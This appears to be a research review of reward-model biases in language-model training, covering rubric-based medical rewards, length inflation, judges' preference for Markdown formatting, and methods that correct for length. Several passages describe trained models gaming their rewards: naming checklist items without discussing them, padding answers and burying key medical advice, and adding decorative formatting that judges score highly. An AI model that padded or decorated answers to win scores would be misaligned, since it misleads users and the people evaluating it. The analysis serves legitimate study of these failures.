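| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
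| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Shorter answers recovered only about 4% of the lost appropriateness, although they were 42% shorter. Grouping the criteria recovered 32% without changing their wording.

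The likely reason is that a length limit doesn't change which content earns points. Before training anything, the team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had requested raised it by 22.7, perhaps because the material happened to meet some criteria or the judge wrongly decided that it did. A model with less room to write therefore still gains more from naming items than from including the main recommendation.

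Grouping changes this. The grouped reward gives credit for a set of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, and $W$ the total weight. For the weighted sum, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at a rate of $w_i/W$. For a group $G$ with combined weight $w_G$, and assuming the criteria are independent, the rate is

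$$\frac{w_G}{W} \prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

so it depends on how likely the answer is to meet the rest of the group.

Suppose one criterion asks for a referral to hospital and another for a reminder to drink fluids, each worth 5 points. If the points are added, a model that starts including the reminder in every answer gains 5 points per answer, whether or not it refers anyone to hospital. If an answer instead earns 10 points for meeting both criteria and nothing otherwise, the same change gains an average of 1 point per answer for a model that already makes the referral 10% of the time, and 9 points for one that makes it 90% of the time.

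In the editing test, naming an item no longer raised the reward once the criteria were grouped. But deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that included it.

As the table shows, just giving the critical criteria more weight did not help. Scoring the whole checklist at once helped about as much as the team's own method, which rewrites each group as a short description and adds conditions under which it fails. So the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. None of the successful versions score each criterion separately and add up the results.

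The paper concludes that length didn't cause the collapse. In support of this, a version of the team's method that gave partial credit for each group produced answers averaging 11,500 characters, nearly as long as those under the weighted sum, but they scored 36.3 for appropriateness instead of 26.0. However, even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The versions that changed how the criteria combine also produced answers averaging at least 9,800 characters and scored at least 17 points below the untrained model. It seems safer to conclude that length wasn't the only cause. Nobody appears to have tested whether answers of 3,000 characters with the same reward would have been as bad.

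A strong KL penalty shortened answers to 4,100 characters and raised appropriateness to 49.3. But coverage rose by less than two points, so the model had learned little, and this result doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

### Where judges welcomed the additions

The team repeated the training for science questions, general dialogue and writing. Two LLM judges then compared answers without a rubric, using instructions that mentioned unnecessary length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored answers on four general criteria: whether they dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, included only material that helps, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The percentages exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts.

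| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model | Change in score on the general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 99% | 10% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 99% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model, and its score on the general criteria also rose. The team can't explain this but suggests that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Another possibility is that extra material in a story or a proposal is often part of what the user asked for, while in medicine it draws attention away from a decision.

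The fields also differ in their rubrics. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, while the others have about 30. Most of the science criteria require a derivation or result, so naming an item isn't enough to meet them. With only four fields, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric.

Science is the most informative case on whether extra content helps, because the judges disagreed about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. Yet when it scored these preferred answers on whether they included only helpful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently gave more weight to the preferred answers' greater completeness than to their unneeded material. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 151 comparisons and the trained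 model's in 15, with no clear preference in the rest.

Both judges could be right. The science prompts ask for surveys of research, and someone starting a literature review may want every method, while someone checking a single finding won't.

### No clinician read these answers

Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but language models graded the answers against them. The team checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts on other HealthBench answers. It scored 0.62 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was largest on criteria about complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

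The measured harm from training also depended on the judge. On the physician criteria, the trained model's score fell by 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna, but only from 78.0 to 69.8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge. After training, this last judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on nearly half of the criteria, up from about a quarter before. The team suggests that the advice may often be present but buried, so a lenient judge gives credit for it and a stricter one doesn't.

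A human reader could decide either way. These scores come closest to considered judgment among the three standards described earlier, but a language model gave them. No one measured outcomes, such as whether parents who read the longer answer took longer to call a doctor.

Physicians could settle part of this question by comparing a model's answers before and after rubric training. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a similar panel of physicians, who compared answers from models and from other physicians on qualities including accuracy, completeness and communication, across 3,500 reviewed responses.

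### OpenAI's length adjustment

In April 2026 OpenAI began adjusting its HealthBench scores for answer length. It said longer answers may contain valuable information, but they also have more chances to meet positive criteria, and unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. It also said a developer could raise its score by making answers longer without making them more useful or safe.

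An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. For an average length of $L$ characters, the adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - c \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $c$ is 2.99 points for the full benchmark. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

| Model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
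| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

After the length adjustment, GPT-5.1 goes from the highest score to the lowest. To estimate $c$, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. This is better than comparing different models, because a model's knowledge stays the same when it writes more. But like other length controls, the adjustment also removes credit for useful facts.

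It therefore shows how much a model gained from the length of its answers compared with what is usual for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,909 more characters than GPT-5.5, which would normally add 11.4 points, but its raw score was only 5.8 points higher.

The linear relationship can't hold for every length. At 11,700 characters, the average for Qwen3-4B after training on the weighted sum, the deduction would be 58 points, about as much as these models score in total.

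The value of $c$ is 2.99 for the full benchmark but only 0.20 for the physician-consensus criteria, so writing more adds far more points on criteria specific to a conversation than on the ones physicians agreed on. This fits the idea that extra content mostly adds minor items. However, OpenAI's models already score about 95% on the consensus criteria, which leaves little room for longer answers to improve the score.

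These near-perfect scores also limit what the experiments with Qwen can show about current chat models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same raw scores on the consensus prompts, 95.8 and 95.7, although GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,171 characters and GPT-5.5's averaged 2,259. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a capable model can evidently write about 4,000 characters without failing the physicians' main requirements.

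Longer answers can also score higher even after the adjustment for length. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, GPT-5.5 wrote about 510 more characters than GPT-5.4 and scored 5.3 points higher. At that benchmark's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the extra length accounts for only 1.5 of those points.

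## Whether formatting helps the reader of a chat window

Headings, lists and bold text can make a 4,000-character answer easier to use by quickly showing the reader where the important part is, without adding any content. For example, a person with a computer problem may get the advice "save your work, close the program, restart the computer" as a sentence or as three numbered steps. The words are the same, but the numbered steps make it easier to find the right place again after looking away to do one of them.

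Formatting can make an ordinary answer look thorough, so people and LLM judges may prefer it even when it is no easier to use. A vote alone doesn't show whether they preferred the answer because it was easier to use or because it looked thorough. The most useful evidence comes from studies that vary the formatting but keep the words the same, or that measure what readers can do with a text.

### Where the formatting appears

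A language model writes plain characters. In Markdown, two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold, a number sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet, and vertical bars separate the columns of a table. The chat window hides these marks and displays the formatting. Reward models and LLM judges normally receive the raw marks, so their scores aren't based on the displayed layout.

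The same answer can look different outside a chat window. A terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, shows the formatting marks unless the program running there converts them. A plain-text field, such as the comment box on a web form, usually shows them too, so a user who pastes in a drafted complaint may have to delete the asterisks. An email shows the formatting only if the message allows it and copying preserved it. Hyphens and numbers still make a readable list in all of these places, but a wide table can turn into rows of misaligned bars.

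Formatting is even harder to convey in speech. If a voice assistant reads a table comparing two phone plans by price and data cell by cell, the listener hears "Basic, ten, five, Plus, fifteen, twenty" and has to remember what each number means. A full sentence is clearer, such as "The Basic plan costs £10 a month and includes 5 gigabytes". Formatting can still help blind people who use a screen reader in the chat window, because properly converted headings usually let them jump between sections.

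The value of formatting therefore depends partly on where the person will use the answer, and the model often lacks that information. A developer's formatting rules can set a sensible default for the chat window, but someone who asks for an email will probably paste it somewhere else.

### Finding information on a page

People skimmed text on screens long before chat models existed. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, reported that 79% of the people he and John Morkes tested always scanned a new web page, and 16% read it word by word. He advised writers to use highlighted keywords, informative subheadings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph, which is close to how chat models now write.

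Morkes and Nielsen tested this advice on five versions of a website about Nebraska. The original had promotional prose. Another version kept the same text but made it easier to scan, with the state's attractions and their visitor numbers in a bulleted list. A third was shorter, a fourth replaced the boasting with neutral language, and a fifth combined all three changes.

Wylie Communications' *Increase understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2022) describes how the researchers timed people as they looked for facts, such as the date Nebraska became a state, and counted wrong answers. The researchers also asked people which attractions they remembered and how they rated the site's quality and ease of use.

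*Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* reports gains in overall usability over the original of 47% for the scannable layout, 58% for the shorter text, 27% for the neutral language and 124% for all three together. The 47% is the most relevant figure because only the layout changed. The overall score combines speed, accuracy, memory and satisfaction, so the 47% doesn't mean that people found facts 47% faster.

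The separate gains add up to 132%, slightly more than the 124% for the combined version. This suggests that a scannable layout still helps when the text is already short and neutral, though the experiment did not test such text without the layout to confirm it.

MyHub's *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages* describes how Morkes and Nielsen later applied their advice to pages from the website of Sun, a computer company. The rewritten site scored 159% higher than the original, according to the abstract in MERLOT's *Web Writing*, and its users finished tasks faster, made fewer errors and remembered more. This is a useful replication with real pages, but it adds little about the separate effects of headings and lists because the rewrite changed length, layout and tone together.

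These results are strong evidence that layout can help people find things, but they may overstate the benefit in a chat window. Visitors to the Nebraska site had to search pages written for everyone, while a chat answer responds to one person's question, and there is little to search if the answer is only three sentences long.

An invented example shows how the benefit depends on length. An answer has eight passages of 60 words, and the reader needs only one, which could be any of them. At 240 words a minute, each passage takes 15 seconds to read, and a heading takes one second. The reader goes through the answer in order and stops after the passage they need.

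| Layout | Average time |
|---|---|
| Prose without headings | 67.5 seconds |
| A clear heading on each passage | 19.5 seconds |
| A vague heading on each passage | 72 seconds |
| Prose with the needed passage first | 15 seconds |

Clear headings save 48 seconds in this eight-passage example, but they would save only 6 seconds if the answer had two passages. Vague headings such as "Key considerations" add reading time because the reader still has to read each passage to find out what it contains. Someone who wants to read all eight passages also gains nothing from headings and spends 8 seconds reading them.

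The option in the last row of the table is faster than any of the others. If a model can identify what the reader needs, putting that first works better than adding headings to a long answer.

### Who prefers formatted answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for format preferences in people, GPT-4 and reward models. For people, they used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers had bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often than the rejected ones. They were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so they had more room for such features. When LMSYS adjusted for both length and formatting with its style control, it attributed most of the effect to length.

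The paper's abstract also describes people as biased towards links and emojis, but the team compared preferred and rejected answers and concluded that people don't share GPT-4's preference for either.

The evidence on models is more direct. The team took answers with a particular feature, removed the feature, and asked each model to compare the two versions. There were 200 pairs for each feature. These are some of the win rates for the formatted version, counting ties as half a win:

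| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat any preference rate far from 50% as bias. This assumes that formatting makes no difference to the reader, and the Nebraska experiment gives good reason to doubt that. A judge that valued ease of use should sometimes prefer the version with a list. But a preference for bold text in 98% or 99% of pairs is hard to defend, because it leaves almost no room for cases where the emphasis is useless or distracting.

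Comparing the models with people would show whether the models favour formatting too much. Soumik made this comparison using 30 pairs of answers, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. He and a volunteer chose the version they would rather read and use. The Markdown was rendered, and the order of the two versions was random. He excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer every time.

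| Who chose | Markdown | Prose | Markdown, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. When ties count as half a win, as in the last column, Llama's rate moves further from the people's rate and GPT-4o's matches it.

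The sample is very small. Soumik gives the 57% a margin of error of about 13 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the 60 choices come from only two people and 30 pairs. One person chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, while two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 50%. The result suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-unanimous preference isn't typical of people, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often people in general prefer Markdown.

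In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, people favoured the versions with more list structure about as often as reward models did. The results may conflict because the pairs differed, but with samples this small, the choice of judges could also explain it.

Soumik concludes that the gap between judges and people reflects bias, because a real readability advantage would have appeared in people's choices too. This doesn't quite follow, since he asked which version people would rather use but didn't time them or test their understanding. A person may like the look of prose and still find a date faster in a list. He also writes that the people saw exactly what the judges saw, but a judge that receives text gets asterisks and number signs instead of rendered formatting.

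The judges' preferences varied by subject, which is consistent with their favouring formatting where it is useful. On a larger set of 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly towards Markdown, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. As Soumik acknowledges, lists and headings are probably more useful in a calculation than in a story. However, each of these results is based on only ten questions.

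### How few examples it takes

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatted examples from a set of preference data, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without the formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in the 200 test pairs.

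| Added pairs, relative to the original data | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. That was enough to turn indifference to lists into a strong preference for them.

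The set-up made this easy because formatting was the only difference between the two answers in each added pair, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them. The rest of the data had no formatting, so no pair favored a plainer answer over a formatted one. Ordinary preference data does include such pairs, and a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less influence there. But if real annotators had even a slight tendency to choose formatted answers, it could bias the reward model as much over tens of thousands of pairs.

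Training a chat model against such a reward then increases formatting. When the team trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, its answers contained more bold text and lists, even with the reward model that had seen no formatted examples. The increase was larger with methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. The team expects models to learn to add lists before they learn to find better facts, because adding a list is much easier.

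Reward models appear to respond to Markdown formatting early in processing. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one with Markdown and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features that were consistently stronger for the Markdown version. Most of the strongest candidates were in the second to fourth of the model's 32 layers.

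Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the RM-Bench pairs where the incorrect answer has more formatting. The models had evidently been rewarding formatting when they should have rewarded correctness. Some uses of those features may still be legitimate, because later layers could in principle combine them with information about the content.

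In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) likewise found signals for bold text, paragraph breaks and other stylistic features mainly in early layers. They illustrate the problem with two answers about why leaves change colour. One is short and correct, while the other has bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". A reward model scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 50.4% chance of winning. The false answer is also longer and makes more claims, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, but it does show a reward model scoring a fabricated explanation at least as high as a true one.

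Zhang and colleagues also built a reward model with two outputs, one of which captures the preference for formatting so that they can discard it. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved on all four parts of a standard benchmark. Deleting every pair with formatting worked less well because it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

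A developer can therefore almost eliminate the effect of formatting on a reward model's scores without making the model worse at judging content. Whether this is desirable depends on the reader, because training on such a reward encourages neither useless bold text nor helpful tables.

### When presentation passes for content

An experiment on how fast answers appear suggests that people often can't say reliably why they preferred an answer, which makes votes for formatted answers harder to interpret. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site that collects votes much as Chatbot Arena does.

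In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly showed the next visitor either a new answer or one of the model's stored answers. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, which took a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored answers filled the screen in a median of 0.3 seconds.

Answers that appeared all at once were 25.8 percentage points less likely (standard error 4.4) to win a vote that had a winner than answers to the same prompt that appeared gradually. The team also found 265 stored texts that had received such votes after being shown each way. With the same wording and formatting, these texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

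Voters could tick reasons for their choice, and they judged the content of the same text differently depending on how it appeared. When it appeared at once rather than gradually, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

The penalty may be larger for long answers, but the evidence is mixed. It was 19.1 points (standard error 10.0) when the two answers averaged under 300 characters, 33.8 points (13.5) between 300 and 1,500, and 48.1 points (6.4) above that. These standard errors are large. Weighted by votes, the three estimates average about 39 points, well above the 25.8 for the whole sample, so splitting the data seems to have changed the estimates for reasons other than length. When the team fitted a single trend across all the votes, the penalty grew by 3.1 points (standard error 2.8)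 each time the expected length of the answer increased 2.7-fold, which is compatible with no growth.

In about 80,000 other votes on answers whose text appeared gradually, those that took longer than usual for their length were no more likely to win. When busy servers caused the delay, doubling the time changed the chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. It also reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%. Long answers take longer to write, so they may also make visitors less likely to ask a second question. Votes can't be used to detect this effect when both answers are slow.

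Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the penalty. Voters may give credit for work they can see, or text that appears gradually may be easier to follow than a full screen that arrives at once. The experiment can't distinguish between them. It also covers only prompts that several people had typed identically, such as requests for the capital of France, and ten prompts account for 62% of the answers in the random draw.

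Formatting may make an answer easier to read or look like a sign of effort, and a voter might call the answer "more complete" in either case. If people can call identical words incomplete because of how they were delivered, headings and bullets may also make an answer seem more complete.

### Telling useful layout from show

Formatting helps when it lets readers find the right information sooner or use it with fewer mistakes. If it only suggests that more work went into the answer, it raises the score without helping the reader.

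Layout can also mislead by implying a structure that the facts don't have. For example, a model that writes in bullets may turn the advice "Top up the boiler if the pressure is low, but if it drops again within a week, call an engineer, because there is probably a leak" into "Top up the pressure", "Check for leaks" and "Call an engineer". The bullets look clearer, but they omit the conditions, so the reader can't tell whether to do all three or when. Numbering them would be worse, because it would present alternatives as a sequence.

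Tests that only strip out the formatting marks can't detect when bullets have left out the connections between ideas. If the answer consists of disconnected bullets, removing the hyphens leaves disconnected sentences, and both versions lack words like "if" and "because". A fair comparison needs a version written as prose from the start.

A better test would compare three versions of the same answer to a question: unformatted prose, the same prose with useful formatting, and the same prose with decoy formatting. The decoy would have as many headings and as much bold text as the useful version, but with vague headings and unimportant words in bold. Readers in one group would each get one version and be timed as they looked up facts in it, while another group would vote between versions.

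| Measure | If formatting helps people find things | If it only signals effort |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a fact, useful formatting against prose | Shorter | About the same |
| Time to find a fact, decoy formatting against prose | About the same or longer | About the same |
| Votes, useful formatting against prose | Useful formatting wins | Useful formatting wins |
| Votes, decoy formatting against prose | No advantage | Decoy formatting wins |

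The third row shows why ordinary votes can't establish whether readers prefer formatting for its looks or its usefulness. Both could contribute. If decoy formatting won 60% of its votes against prose and useful formatting won 75%, looks would explain part of the preference and usefulness the rest.

To detect false structure, the researchers would add a bulleted version and ask readers questions about how the points relate, such as what to do if the boiler loses pressure again. If readers gave more wrong answers than with connected prose, that would show the bullets had removed connections between the points, even if readers found single facts faster.

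As a further check on text that appears gradually, Chen and colleagues propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. The equivalent for formatting would be to tell half the voters that a program automatically adds headings and bold text to every answer. If this weakened their preference for formatting, they had probably been treating it as a sign of effort.

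Timing how long readers take to find a fact would be easier than measuring whether they make better decisions. Suppose finding a fact takes 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Detecting a difference of 5 seconds would take about 250 people per version if each looked up one fact, and fewer if each looked up several.

Reward models and LLM judges could score the same versions without any volunteers. If one gave decoy formatting as much credit as useful formatting, it would be rewarding formatting whether or not it helps the reader. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judges compare answers, or telling judges to ignore them. That would address this bias, but it would also hide real differences in usability, and the experts in GDPval did give weight to layout.

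Researchers should also repeat the lookup task wherever people use the text. Clear headings might save most of a minute in a chat window, but in a form field that shows every asterisk, the same answer could be slower to use than plain prose.

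## What happens when length is taken out of the reward

If developers stop rewarding length, a trained model's answers should get worse if the extra length carried useful content, but not if it did nothing for readers. Attempts to correct length bias therefore test whether the extra length was useful, even though most of their designers only wanted a better training method.

Singhal and colleagues' attempts to limit length lowered the reward, but that alone doesn't show that the answers got worse. In the five-fact example, deducting 1.5 points per fact would move the policy from five facts to three, which lowers the original score but serves the reader better. Showing real harm requires other evidence, such as human judgments or questions with known answers.

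### A price on every token

The simplest correction deducts a fixed amount for each token. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score and $L(y)$ for the number of tokens, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

With a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, an extra 20-token sentence increases the reward only if it raises the score by more than $20\alpha$. An answer with many valuable facts can still be long. But the penalty is the same for every reader, so answers are still too long for hurried readers and too short for patient ones.

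Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out the more basic problem that the length deduction doesn't depend on how good the answer is, so a policy can always gain some reward by writing less. Of two useless answers, the shorter one gets the higher reward, so training encourages brevity even when an answer contains nothing worth condensing. When the team tried deductions of several sizes, answers quickly got shorter and the reward before the deduction fell.

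Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R(x,y) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $R$ lies between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of a group of answers the policy wrote to the same prompt. A useless answer scores close to 0 whatever its length, so brevity raises the score only when the answer is good. Because length is measured against the group's average, the policy isn't penalized when a prompt needs a long answer.

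For mathematics and code, the team set $\alpha$ to 0.33, so an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. For chat they used 0.00133, so doubling the length lowers the reward by little more than a thousandth. Such a small deduction can still matter because GRPO, the training method, scores each answer by its difference from the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards within the group. When all eight answers to a chat prompt earn nearly the same reward, a tiny difference in length can determine which of them training encourages.

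### Two scores instead of one

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the reward model itself rather than apply a deduction to its score. A reward model normally turns its internal representation of an answer into a score through one final layer, called a head. ODIN's reward model has two heads, one for length and one for quality, and is trained so that the sum of their scores predicts which answers people preferred. Extra terms in the training objective push the length head's score to follow the number of tokens, push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and discourage the two heads from using the same information. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone.

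The correction reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on unseen human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people preferred the shorter of two answers, the reward model still scored the longer one higher more often than not. It matched people's choice in 39.3% of these pairs before the correction and 45.4% after it. One possible reason is that the team measured correlation across answers to many different prompts, which is a poor guide to how the model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

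GPT-4 and a group of eight college students both preferred policies trained on the quality head to policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The team asked the students to consider brevity and directness, but it had matched the policies for average length, so brevity can't explain much of the result. Because of this matching, the comparison shows that the content got better at a given length, but not whether a longer answer would have been better still.

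### A direction for length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit a finished reward model without training it again. Just before scoring, the model represents the prompt and the answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. The team records the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions, and subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes in the activations that goes with greater length. With $p$ for this direction, scaled to a length of one, and $h$ for the activations of a new answer, the correction is

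$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This removes whatever part of the activations lies along the length direction and passes the rest to the final layer.

Suppose there are only two activations, the first tracking length and the second tracking content. A long answer has the values 5 and 2, and a short one has 1 and 3. The final layer multiplies the first value by 0.3 and adds the second, so the long answer scores higher, 3.5 to 3.3. The correction sets the first value to zero for both, so the short answer then scores higher, 3 to 2. If the first value had also recorded whether the answer explains its steps, the correction would have removed that information too.

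### Shorter answers with the same scores

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the extra length was unnecessary. They trained two Qwen3 models, with hidden reasoning switched off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena users. They ran the training twice for each model, once with standard GRPO and once with their rescaled reward.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
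|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, standard training raised the larger model's score by 13.4 points and doubled the length of its answers. The rescaled reward raised the score by 15.6 points and lengthened the answers by seven tokens. An LLM judge rather than people produced these scores, but the team didn't adjust them for length, so a judge biased towards long answers would have favoured standard training. That makes the result more convincing than the AlpacaEval scores, which are adjusted for length and may therefore give too little credit to useful content in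 the longer answers.

The judge could still have missed flaws in the shorter answers. A score above 90 leaves little room to reward an answer for being more complete, and a judge that doesn't check facts won't detect whether the shorter answers contain more errors. The shorter answers must also have changed in some way to gain 15.6 points, but scores and token counts don't show whether they had better content, more headings or a more confident tone.

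Answers kept getting longer during training under standard GRPO, but under the rescaled reward they got longer and then shorter again. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding improvements and then removing what it didn't need. If they are right, longer answers may have helped the policy learn even though the answers at the end of training didn't need the length.

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the judge. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 52.4% of the problems from a 2024 competition, using about 13,200 tokens per problem. Training with standard GRPO raised its score to 57.1% with 11,100 tokens, and training with the rescaled reward instead raised it to 60.1% with 7,900. Four other models, trained mainly for brevity by their developers, scored between 47.9% and 51.7%, all below the starting model. The comparison is loose because those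 models had different training data. Most of the tokens are also reasoning that a chat user would never read. Still, the results suggest that moderate pressure to shorten answers can leave accuracy intact when heavier pressure would reduce it.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections in one experiment. Their own method starts with a small network that predicts a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. They then retrain the reward model so that it still predicts people's preferences but no longer follows that network's predictions. The table shows the results of using each reward model to label the data for a DPO run. The win rates are based on GPT-4's comparisons of the answers with those of the model before DPO, and they aren't adjusted for length.

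| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B win rate | Tokens | Gemma 2 9B win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 254 | 59.8% | 267 |
| Penalty per token | 62.9% | 227 | 60.0% | 250 |
| Two heads, length head discarded | 63.2% | 244 | 61.2% | 214 |
| Fitted length curve | 67.3% | 174 | 61.6% | 189 |

Every correction shortened the answers, and none lowered the win rate. In a separate best-of-8 test with Gemma, two of the corrections scored 0.2 and 0.5 points below the ordinary reward model, but the fitted curve did better than the ordinary reward model with both Gemma and the other model tested. The answers were short even before the correction, so these results are weak evidence about answers of 2,000 tokens.

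The ordinary reward model's score rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, with a slight decline in some cases. A constant penalty per token therefore keeps penalising length beyond that point, where there is little bias left to remove.

Zhao and colleagues also split their test data by whether people had preferred the shorter or the longer answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they preferred the shorter one and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where they preferred the longer one. The team describes the drop as the loss of a shortcut, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs. But some people presumably chose the longer answer for its detail, and the reward model may have become less sensitive to detail as well. The team concedes that human preference may depend partly on length, for example when users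 explicitly ask for a detailed answer.

### Reward models that punish length

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove length bias by curating their training data. Fein and colleagues tested whether this overcorrected. They used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a solution can be long or short without changing the final answer.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. The team kept one correct solution per problem, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, bringing the average to 477 words. Each of five reward models had to choose between the incorrect solution and either the short or the long version of the correct one. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should do equally well in both cases.

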